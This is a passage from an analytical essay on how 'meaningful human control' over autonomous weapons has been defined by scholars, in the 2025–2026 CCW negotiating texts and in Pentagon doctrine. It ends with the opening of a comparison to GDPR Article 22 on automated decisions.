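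The risk to civilians grows smoothly as an attack gets larger. Suppose that a civilian vehicle that the weapon could mistake for a target enters each square kilometre 0.002 times an hour on average, at random. Over *A* square kilometres and *t* hours, the chance that at least one enters is

1 − e^(−0.002 × *A* × *t*)

This gives about 2 per cent for the commander's ten square kilometres and one hour, 0.5 per cent for five square kilometres and half an hour, and 45 per cent for fifty square kilometres and six hours. Article 36 reasons that, in equally complex surroundings, more area and more time always mean less control. But the curve has no point where one attack becomes two, so negotiators would have to choose a limit or leave the matter to commanders. Article 36 admits that existing law does not settle the question.

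Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from weapons that armed forces already use. They asked how soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft too far away to see, and crews launching torpedoes differ from someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They answered that operators make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing and the operators' training must also ensure effective control over its use.

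Tying the amount of information to lawfulness is an improvement, because the inspector can then ask whether the commander had good grounds to expect the weapon to hit only military objectives. Crootof expects states to move from arguing about "meaningful" to arguing about "informed decisions", "sufficient information" and "proper training". Horowitz and Scharre also leave open the level at which somebody must exercise control. It could be the senior officer who writes the rules of engagement, the commander who orders the attack, or the people who design the weapon. In the tractor case, each of them might have known something the others did not.

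The United States has preferred a different phrase. A 2012 Pentagon directive required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36 thinks the choice of adjective matters little, because "appropriate", "effective" and "necessary" are all vague until somebody describes the control they refer to. A more important difference is that the American requirement applies to the weapon's design. A weapon that gave the commander a clear display and a way to limit the area would comply even if the commander used them carelessly.

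The directive has an advantage over the other formulations because it comes with measures an inspector can check. Horowitz and Scharre list them: safety mechanisms in the hardware and software, realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, time limits, protection against tampering, and training. But the directive is one government department's internal instruction, so the tractor driver's family cannot rely on it.

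The most detailed attempt is Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), from the University of Amsterdam. It collects proposals that governments, NGOs and scholars made between 2013 and 2021 and arranges their common elements in the order in which a commander would meet them. It centres on the "deployer", whoever makes the initial decision to use the weapon.

The sequence starts with awareness of the weapon, its surroundings, and how it will react to them, including to enemy countermeasures. Weaponeering, the military term for matching a weapon to a target, gives the deployer a chance to reject the weapon. Context control means limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, or changing the surroundings, for instance by closing a road to civilians. Prediction and accountability follow from these steps, since a deployer who has taken them can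 roughly foresee what the weapon will do and will find it harder to claim not to have known. The steps can also compensate for one another. A deployer who does not fully understand the software can confine the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter time, or not use it.

This gives the inspector much more to examine. The commander could have asked what else matched the target profile, chosen a weapon that an operator steers, or waited until the farmers had gone home. But Kwik leaves it to later work to determine how much transparency and reconnaissance the law demands. The sources also openly disagree on whether an operator must keep a live link to the weapon and be able to intervene. Kwik found agreement on the other elements partly because nobody had objected to them. A government that has never mentioned a requirement may still resist it once it appears in a treaty.

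Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for human control. Tracing requires that some person understood the system and could accept responsibility for it. Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Roughly, if the facts had differed in a way that mattered to the people in charge, the system would have acted differently. The commander wanted to destroy armour and spare farmers. If the weapon would have fired whether the vehicle was a tank or a tractor, it did not track those reasons, even if the commander understood the software perfectly and accepted responsibility for using it.

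A "system" in this sense can include people and procedures, which makes the condition useful for diagnosing failures. In Minab, the site had become a school years before the strike. That was a decisive reason not to attack, but nothing in the targeting process responded to it.

Engineers can test a weapon for tracking by changing one fact at a time, for example by driving tractors across a firing range. A legislator would still have to decide how many tractors the weapon may hit and which reasons count when a commander's conflict with the law. Tracking is a property of a system, so the legislator would also have to give a person the duty to ensure it.

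The table compares the five formulations with the existing duty to take precautions in attack.

| Formulation | Whom it binds | What they must do | When | How to check | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2016 | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Have accurate information, judge, and be able to intervene in time | Each attack, but the size of an attack is open | Open: how much information is enough | Accountability, with no stated consequence |
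| Horowitz and Scharre | Operators, and those who design, test and train | Decide consciously, knowing enough to act lawfully | Open: rules of engagement, attack or design | Open: what counts as informed | Each person answers for their own part |
| US directive, 2012 | The defence department | Build weapons that allow "appropriate" judgement | Mainly design and testing | Tests, safety mechanisms, training | An internal matter |
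| Kwik | The person who decides to use the weapon | Understand it, choose it or reject it, limit its use | From planning to the assessment after the strike | Limits on area and time are easy to check, understanding is not | Existing law on responsibility |
| Tracking | Nobody in particular | Ensure that the system responds to relevant reasons | Whenever the system acts | Tests with changed facts, pass mark open | Left to tracing |
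| Existing duty of precautions | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians | Before and during each attack | Investigation of what they knew and could have done | State responsibility, and prosecution if the attack was a crime |

The definitions should not be faulted for the gaps in the last column, since NGOs and scholars do not write penal codes. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), argues that a binding requirement of control would promote accountability for unlawful acts. Crootof replies that it would not close the gap in criminal law, because her hard case, in which nobody acted wilfully, can arise even with a well-trained operator, a well-tested weapon and good information. Kwik is more hopeful, but mainly considers reckless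 deployers. Crootof and Kwik can both be right, because a control requirement makes it easier to convict a careless commander but not a careful one.

### The case against the phrases

Ekelhof's case for distributed control, in her post for the ICRC's blog, is also an objection to definitions based on one ultimate decision, though it applies to some more than others. Horowitz and Scharre accept that one person may choose the target and another release the weapon, without either having the complete picture. Article 36 also accepts that information comes from many people, but insists that an understanding of the aim, the weapon and the surroundings must at some point "coalesce" into an informed judgement. Article 36 has the better argument. In Minab, as far as anyone outside the US military can tell, that understanding never came together in one place, and a definition that only required everyone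 to do their own part would have missed the failure.

Ekelhof also objects that talk of *keeping* meaningful control assumes that armed forces have it now. Horowitz and Scharre make the same point in response to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. In 2014 ICRAC asked that a commander have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", enough time to deliberate, and a way to call off the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They also count at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, without a person approving each shot.

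ICRAC's wording was too strict for a rule covering all weapons. But the catapult is a weaker precedent than it looks, because its crew chose where to aim the stone even though they could not recall it. The commander in the tractor case chose only an area of ten square kilometres and let the weapon select where to strike within it.

Horowitz and Scharre think that a practical definition should not rule out weapons that armed forces use without controversy. The problem with deriving the standard from accepted weapons is that every uncontroversial practice passes automatically, including any that escaped controversy only because nobody had looked closely. Even familiar defensive systems make grave mistakes. Horowitz and Scharre mention that in 2003 the American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots.

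Ekelhof warns that a treaty or declaration based on a misunderstanding of how armed forces choose targets could weaken existing law. Crootof gives an example of how this might happen. A commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided weapon or a piloted bomber. The bomber may seem to involve more human control, but the guided weapon may need less explosive, endanger fewer civilians and expose no pilot. A rule that put control first would then push the commander towards the more harmful choice. A new rule could also give armed forces an excuse if lawyers began to treat human approval as evidence that an attack was lawful.

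Article 36 also sees a danger to existing law, but from leaving control undefined. Governments often answer concerns about autonomous weapons by pointing to the legal reviews they carry out before adopting a new weapon. Those reviews apply concepts such as "attack" and "specific military objective". If autonomous weapons gradually widen what lawyers accept as a single attack, they will have loosened the test they are supposed to pass. A rule could heed both this warning and Crootof's by settling how much one human judgement may cover, without letting control override the protection of civilians.

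Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that better wording would help. In the ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), she accepts that the concept of meaningful human control may help legislators but warns against confusing it with the ability to act as a moral agent. She thinks complex technology influences what its users notice, want and regard as a decision, as smartphones changed people's habits of attention in ways landlines never did. Much of the public debate, in her view, treats military technology merely as a tool that people use for their own ends.

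Schwarz gives three reasons to expect human control to shrink. When people work with computers, they tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. The software can process only what somebody has turned into data. And the main attraction of autonomous weapons is speed, so they are designed to leave humans less time to think. In a longer article, *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she cites the US Army's ATLAS programme, which aimed to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could manually. Its software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, so the operator formally decides, but only among options the software has selected.

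In 2018 Schwarz could point out that software struggled with relationships such as friendship and enmity, but today's language models interpret descriptions of them far better. They still can't interpret what nobody recorded, such as who is now carrying a phone. Her argument about speed is strong against rules that rely on a person stepping in at the last moment, but much weaker against limits that a commander sets beforehand, because a person can take a week to decide that a weapon may not fly over farmland. Her reasoning also gives legislators grounds to forbid some uses of these weapons, since a rule that requires more control than any operator can exercise is in effect a ban on using the weapon that way.

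### Open words that do work in law

Defenders of the phrases reply that law routinely uses open-ended terms. Courts apply "reasonable care" to surgeons, drivers and landlords without a list of permitted acts, and each judgment makes the phrase a little more definite. Armed forces also work under rules that require "feasible" precautions. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons defines these as precautions that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, which is hardly more precise than "feasible" itself.

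Crootof argues that imprecision is useful, because states can agree on a principle first and work out later what it requires. Flexible terms also suit technology that is still changing. She compares meaningful human control with the bans on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Both bans settle the extreme cases and leave room for honest disagreement about the cases in between. If governments considered human control whenever they reviewed a new weapon, their practice would gradually show what the term means.

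She adds a safeguard she calls an interpretive floor. Distinction, proportionality and precautions take priority, so no reading of "meaningful human control" may permit what they forbid or put soldiers and civilians in more danger for the sake of more control. This resolves the bomber example, but the inspector still can't use it to judge whether the commander knew enough about the farmland.

Crootof's example of anti-personnel landmines shows how slowly practice can settle the meaning of an open term. Campaigners argued that the mines were already unlawful because they are indiscriminate by nature. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, are not indiscriminate. The general standard did not resolve the dispute. Many states eventually banned the mines outright in a 1997 treaty, which the United States did not join.

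"Feasible" has worked better because it is the one word left open to interpretation in an otherwise complete duty. The duty of precautions already specifies whom it binds, what they must do and when, so a court has only to judge how much was practicable. "Meaningful human control" leaves open who must have control, over what and when, as well as how much is enough. The comparison with "reasonable" therefore supports using an open adjective, but not the phrase as a whole. The comparison also assumes that a court will apply the standard. Civil courts decide thousands of negligence claims, while armed forces review their own weapons, mostly in private.

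### Different control for different weapons

In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), the international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that it was a mistake to look for a single formula for human control. A definition strict enough for a weapon that searches for targets in a town would, they say, forbid a missile shield that fires at incoming rockets. A looser one, such as a Dutch proposal that located control at the planning stage, would leave a loitering weapon unrestrained once it was in the air.

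Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with three reasons for having a human involved. The human has to catch malfunctions before they kill the wrong people, be answerable for violations, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They then adapt computer scientist Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control. Their fuller report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, which ICRAC published, rules out the lowest level.

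| Level | What the software does | What the human does | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No part in choosing targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Planned attacks on known targets, or places where a human confirms that there are no civilians |
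| 4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | Defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome |
| 5 | Selects and attacks within a mission set at the start | Nothing further | Never |

Levels 3 and 4 would be exceptions that states had to agree on internationally, written as if-then rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works. Loitering, learning and operating in swarms all make a weapon harder to predict, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, justify the strict default by pointing to uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave. One of their examples is the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours and attack enemy radars without further human action.

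Under this approach, the commander in the tractor case broke the rule when he launched the weapon, whatever he knew about farmers, because it loitered over inhabited farmland and chose its own targets. The approach also answers the objection that any serious standard would outlaw accepted defensive systems. To help with checking, states would have to tell one another which weapons they treat as exceptions and why.

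But the levels are defined by who performs each step, and a person can perform a step with almost no knowledge. If Abraham's sources are right about Lavender, the software suggested people and an officer approved each one in about 20 seconds, which is level 2 or 3. In Minab, too, the site was a planned target that people had approved, so by this logic level 3 would have been enough for an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that at level 3 the human only has to confirm that nothing has changed in a way that affects the lawfulness of the attack. Nobody in Minab was able to confirm that. They also want training against automation bias and systems that explain their suggestions, but neither gives an operator facts that the system lacks.

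The objection to the wording is therefore only partly right. The vagueness of "meaningful" is tolerable, because lawyers routinely work with such words and existing law can set a minimum standard. A phrase also has to settle who must control what, and when, before it can serve as a rule. A treaty can supply most of this by combining the existing duties of those who plan or decide on an attack with levels of control for each kind of weapon. It is harder to specify what the person must know and to check that they knew it. An inspector can measure the area and time within which a commander allowed a weapon to operate, but judging whether the commander had "sufficient information" requires finding out what was in the target file, how old it was, and whether anybody read it.

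Compliance is also harder to check than it was for landmines, because control is not a physical feature of the weapon. A change in settings could let a drone that had needed an operator's approval attack without it. Amoroso and Tamburrini call verification crucial but do not work out how to do it. Inspectors would need logs and target files, which armed forces seldom show to outsiders.

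## How the weapons talks turned human control into text

Governments have negotiated over human control of weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, which means a text passes if nobody formally objects, so one government can block what all the others want. A participant from a South Korean peace group writes in OhmyNews that negotiators look first for wording harmless enough for every state to accept.

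In 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the Group and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The Group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The official adoption date is 4 September 2026, but the chair proposed stopping the clock that evening, and the states finished behind closed doors at about three the next morning.

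### The draft of December 2025

The central phrase in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On its own, the phrase is no more precise than "meaningful human control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked governments in 2025 whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected and engaged a target.

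But the draft also lists measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- Make sure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human, including by learning while in use.
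- Make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An inspector could use this list to see that the commander whose loitering weapon hit a tractor had limited the type of target, the time and the area, but not the number of engagements. With a limit of two, the weapon would have stopped after the second armoured vehicle and the tractor driver would have lived, but with a limit of three it would still have killed him. The draft contains no criteria the inspector could use to choose between those limits.

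Such limits reduce harm even if the commander knows little about the farmland, but they don't oblige the commander to find out more. Under one clause of the draft, states should ensure, through testing and training, that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects. Like Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, this clause is mostly about the system. The draft leaves the question of who is in the fields that afternoon to the general law on precautions.

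### What the September report lost

The chair circulated a new rolling text in June 2026, a draft report in July, further suggestions in August and a revised report on 3 September. One more day and a night of closed talks followed before the text was adopted. Human Rights Watch calls the adopted text "significantly watered down" and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

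| Subject | Draft of 18 December 2025 | During 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of humans | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The chair proposes the reverse order | "Control and human judgment", with a new sentence on judgement |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | Absent, though in an earlier version | Back in the July draft | Removed |
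| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Israel objects to the passage | Removed |
| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | The chair deletes the paragraph on 3 September | Absent |
| Design and development | Rules apply to both | | References removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | The US, the UK and Israel want narrower wording | Law applicable in armed conflict (the chair), or humanitarian law only (Human Rights Watch) |

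Most of the losses that campaigners report can be confirmed by checking the official December draft, which contained both the passage on ethics and the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. The list of four terms that starts with "predictable" was in an earlier rolling text, but in January Human Rights Watch protested in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the terms had gone. They were back by July, since the ICRC urged governments to keep them in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Comparing the September text with December's therefore shows no change in these terms, but comparing it with July's shows a serious one.

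According to OhmyNews, the terms would have required that people could predict how the weapon would behave, rely on it to behave that way every time, reconstruct events after an accident, and explain why it targeted a particular person. OhmyNews concludes that without these requirements, nobody need be responsible. That is too strong, because governments kept provisions on responsibility and the general law on war crimes still applies. But it will be harder for a prosecutor to show what a commander knew if nobody had a duty to make the weapon traceable.

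The chair also made a smaller change, to the clause on understanding, which matters at least as much here. In the session of 3 September, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would instead ensure that the weapon's use and effects *can* be understood (United Nations, 2026). His later summary of the adopted report keeps that wording. The hospital in the earlier example would have met this standard even though the nurse did not understand the gap in the allergy check, because the gap was mentioned in the manual and anyone could have understood it.

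He dropped the paragraph on manufacture because no verb could get consensus. Some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the subject to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted this on the record but did not block the report.

It is less clear how much the scope of the law narrowed. Human Rights Watch reports that only humanitarian law remains. When In den Bosch presented the report a week later, he spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to a UN transcript. Norway had said that similar American wording meant much the same as the broader text, because human rights law can also apply in war. Pakistan disagreed, arguing that some obligations arise before anybody contemplates an attack. The difference affects a military lawyer deciding which rules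 the commander needs to know about.

### Why the order of two words mattered

The United States, followed by the United Kingdom, Israel, Japan and South Korea, wanted "control" to come before "human judgment". Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China preferred the original order. According to OhmyNews, Egypt objected that control is meaningful only if judgment comes first, and that a state might claim to comply with the reversed phrase by fitting a safety device to the machine.

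Supporters of the change gave reasons that are not obviously evasive. In the debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Israel argued that "human judgement and control", read as one concept, suggests that somebody must supervise the weapon continuously. The British delegate said human mechanisms were only one kind of control, since armed forces also govern their weapons through design, testing and procedure. Pakistan replied that people set the area, duration and target profile, and that only people could. Without "human" before it, "control" might seem to be something a machine could exercise over itself.

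The harder dispute was about what the human has to do. The chair suggested that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan feared that a sincere prediction would then satisfy the requirement, whether or not the commander could restrain the weapon. Israel had the opposite concern, that the wording might require a human determination for each use, which it does not believe the law demands.

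Ireland proposed that humans must also keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore called this unworkable because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Norway answered that nobody was asking for constant control. It argued that if the law requires a fresh judgement at some point, a person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

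Singapore's example is persuasive for air defence but much less so for a weapon that circles over farmland for an hour, because the facts have plenty of time to change. Wording that covers both cases has to be loose, and Ireland and Norway eventually got such wording into the report. In the version OhmyNews quotes, people need to judge which measures will ensure compliance with humanitarian law and "to implement such measures in practice", however they exercise control.

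This largely answers Egypt's point, because a safety device is not enough unless a human has judged it the right measure for the purpose. It also partly answers Pakistan's, because the human must act as well as believe. But the sentence is about choosing measures, and it does not specify which human must choose them, at what stage, or with what information about the target. If planners had sent an autonomous weapon to Minab, they could have chosen a tight perimeter and a short time window, implemented both, and still hit the school.

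### Limits that may or may not be obligatory

The ICRC's view of control is more permissive than its campaign for a treaty might suggest. Its delegate agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, only human control over its *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. Humans exercise that control through the limits on targets, time and area, so the ICRC considers the list a minimum. It argued that every measure on the list is required for every autonomous weapon, though the details will vary.

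Canada did not see the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel regarded them as practical tools and wanted the list to begin with what measures "can include, where appropriate". Bangladesh warned that phrases like "can limit" already risked turning essential safeguards into options. The chair's introductory wording left open whether the measures were required, and Norway called it "quite clever" for making them neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan wanted obligations but accepted the ambiguity, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either."

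Wording that is neither mandatory nor optional is a sensible way to reach consensus, but it makes a poor rule because it is hard to enforce.

Governments also argued over which limits to name. The chair left the number of engagements out of the suggestions for the final session, reasoning that "scale of operation" covered it. Norway wanted it restored because a weapon that needs new authority after a set number of strikes stays closer to what the commander intended. Nigeria, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC also asked for it back. In the tractor case, it was the only limit that could have saved the driver without anyone knowing he was there.

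The restriction to military objects had been dropped even earlier, before the July draft. The ICRC asked governments to restore it in a stricter form, "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning is a lawful target then, but it may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon launched on the morning's information could still hit it. The proposal would prevent many errors of that kind. It would not have helped in Minab, because it protects civilians only if the records of what a place is are accurate, and the outdated database described a site that would presumably have counted as military by nature.

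These measures partly answer the charge that human control is too abstract to apply. They tell a commander what to limit, and an inspector can find out from the weapon's settings whether the commander did so, which is an advance on the word "meaningful". As the ICRC acknowledged, though, the measures contain no thresholds for area or time, so almost any number complies. They are addressed to states, which would then have to bind their own commanders. Checking is also mostly internal, since the December draft has states reviewing their own weapons, exchanging practices voluntarily and investigating incidents through "internal mechanisms". Because most of the limits are set before launch, they do not answer the complaint by Human Rights Watch (2025) that a human should exercise control at the time of the attack.

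### Which systems the report covers

A rule on control also needs to define what must be controlled. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can, without intervention by its human operator, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life".

The word "capable" matters because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The chair put this on record on 4 September, in a session transcribed by the United Nations. This reading closes an obvious loophole, since a drone that normally waits for an operator's approval, but can attack without it after a change of settings, falls within the definition whichever setting is in use.

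Another phrase in the definition may have opened a new loophole. According to OhmyNews, a system falls outside the definition if it attacks a "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan worried that a group might be defined by a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, and that the machine would then choose its victims while its owner claimed that a human had. OhmyNews adds the example of a farmer who could fit such a profile because he wears a khaki shirt and carries a rucksack and a long-handled tool.

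The chair's recorded understanding addresses much of this concern. Under it, the people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. A system that picks objects from a category is still covered. On that reading, the commander in the tractor case was using an autonomous weapon, because "armoured vehicles in these ten square kilometres" is a category. But the chair's statement is not part of paragraph 25, and a government that prefers another reading can point out that the six delegations asked for clearer wording and did not get it.

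Most decision-support systems fall outside the definition. With both Lavender and Maven, a human decision came between the software's output and the strike, however little the human knew. The Geneva text would therefore not cover the two cases that have done the most to show how an uninformed human can approve a machine's output, even if all its measures were strict and binding.

There is one possible exception. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The adopted text refers more loosely to components "operating together". In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, the software that proposes a target might count as part of the weapon merely because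 it can supply targets to an autonomous one. States might then have to include it in their legal reviews of new weapons. The chair maintained that the new wording means the same as the old, and Sari thinks it unclear whether anybody intended the wider result. Even the wider reading would cover targeting software only where the network includes an autonomous weapon that the software can supply.

The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias. The people most exposed to that bias are reviewers who approve a system's suggestions one after another, but the definition is least likely to cover weapons that need such a reviewer.

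### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has opposed fixed standards of control for years. It argues, as Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), that humanitarian law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that people remain accountable throughout. It also argues that a single threshold could not suit both a counter-drone system under attack and a loitering munition in a city, and might put armed forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore it. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

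Russia reaches a similar policy by a different route. It told the September meeting that human control is an important element of compliance, and that each state should decide on its forms and methods. A state can readily promise human control if it alone decides what that means. Article 36 had feared in 2013 that the phrase would be used this way.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control at every phase. It added that "must" in the report reflects only obligations a state already has. It also said that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the detailed rules on precautions.

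Part of this opposition is aimed at constant direct control, which few governments demanded. According to Norway, the July draft already made clear that human judgement and control need not mean that. The argument about thresholds is better, since a threshold that is prudent in a town may be pointless at sea. But setting different thresholds for different weapons, as Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed, would resolve this problem. The claim that existing law is sufficient is the weakest, since that law leaves open how large a single attack may be.

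"Good faith" is the part of the American wording that bears most directly on context. Israel supported a similar US suggestion, under which people would weigh the relevant factors in good faith using the information reasonably available at the time. This is fair to individuals, who should not be punished for not knowing what they could not have known, but it is dangerous as a standard for an organisation unless "available" includes information held elsewhere in the organisation, like the analyst's note about the school in Minab.

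Austria wanted the opposite of what the United States wanted and still accepted the report. Its delegate complained that a few states had brought fundamental changes "at last minute", but regarded the agreed elements as a basis for negotiating a treaty. Campaigners reasoned in much the same way. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* that three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours". Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International nevertheless asked governments to begin negotiations from the diluted text, with a one-year deadline, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

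### The Review Conference

By September, 70 of the CCW's members supported starting treaty negotiations, up from 66 in August (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). That is about 55 per cent, enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW doesn't make this decision by voting.

The members met for their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and the proposal failed.

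In the early hours of 21 November, the conference agreed on a two-year mandate for the expert group to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The result could be a binding protocol or, as Mother Jones points out, optional rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but noted that the Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, as Anews reports, reminded governments that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations.

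In September Austria had warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. The new mandate is somewhat better, because the Group must now produce an instrument, not just its elements. But the Group still works by consensus, and the governments that resisted the word "shall" will take part.

In September, 128 states could agree on several pages about control, judgement and limits, as long as the text was non-binding. In November they could not agree on anything binding, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle to a binding agreement.

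### The Pentagon's own rules

In June 2026 Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April, while the Group was working on its text, without announcing the change. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Baum and Laux's terms, the human would change from a gate into a switch. The doctrine adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

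The same document cautions that commanders remain responsible, that the military must avoid over-reliance on AI output, and that automation is no substitute for human thinking. It describes "unambiguous ethical guidelines" as necessary but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement and the new chapter can both be true, since the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future.

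Unlike the Geneva text, this doctrine covers the whole process of choosing targets, including the software that recommends them, so it applies to the stage at which the Minab strike went wrong. Under the doctrine, AI would compare target data from several sources to corroborate it. Some targeting specialists told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public maps could flag anomalies for a human to review. The school had a football pitch visible from space, so such a check might have helped more than another person's approval. But it would help only if somebody had the time and authority to act on the flag, and the doctrine also aims to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it.

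A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, covers the weapons themselves and sets the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." The Pentagon updated it in 2023, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to revise it again. The 90 days ended in September, the same month the United States joined the consensus in Geneva.

An internal directive is easy to change, and other commitments may depend on it. Earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic sought contractual limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and insisted on "any lawful use". Its later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control, according to Mako and Al-Thani. The protection this provides depends on whether the contract fixes the policy as it stood at signing or follows later Pentagon revisions.

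## How European law requires a human in decisions about people

Unlike the Pentagon, which can rewrite its own directive on human judgment, a bank or an employer in the European Union has to follow rules set by others, which customers and staff can enforce in court. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has applied since 2018, and lawsuits under it have required judges to decide whether a human took a real part in a decision or only signed it.

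### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. It must then offer safeguards, including at least the person's right to have a human step in, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. A human can therefore take a real part in the decision, so that Article 22 no longer applies, or reconsider it afterwards if the person objects.

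Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, as described in the Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"; Metikoš, 2023). If any human contribution were enough, an employer could avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "confirm" on each dismissal.

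Under Article 22, courts need the idea of meaningful human involvement only to determine which decisions the prohibition covers, whereas campaigners in the weapons talks want a duty to keep meaningful control over every attack. A bank whose reviewers contribute nothing may still be acting lawfully if one of the exceptions applies and it offers the safeguards. A judge can more easily find that a particular reviewer did too little than define how much would be enough in every case.

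### A credit score that was already the decision

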